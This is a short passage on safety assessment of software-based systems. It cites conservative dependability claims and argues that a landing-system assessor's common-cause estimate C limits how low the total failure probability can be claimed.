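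Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that assessors can rarely be certain of a safety claim and will continue to rely partly on expert judgement. That is a reason to state the judgement about shared causes as a number, as Littlewood and Rushby do with C. If an assessor of a landing system isn't willing to put C below 10⁻⁵, filling more pose cells won't bring the total down to 10⁻⁹.
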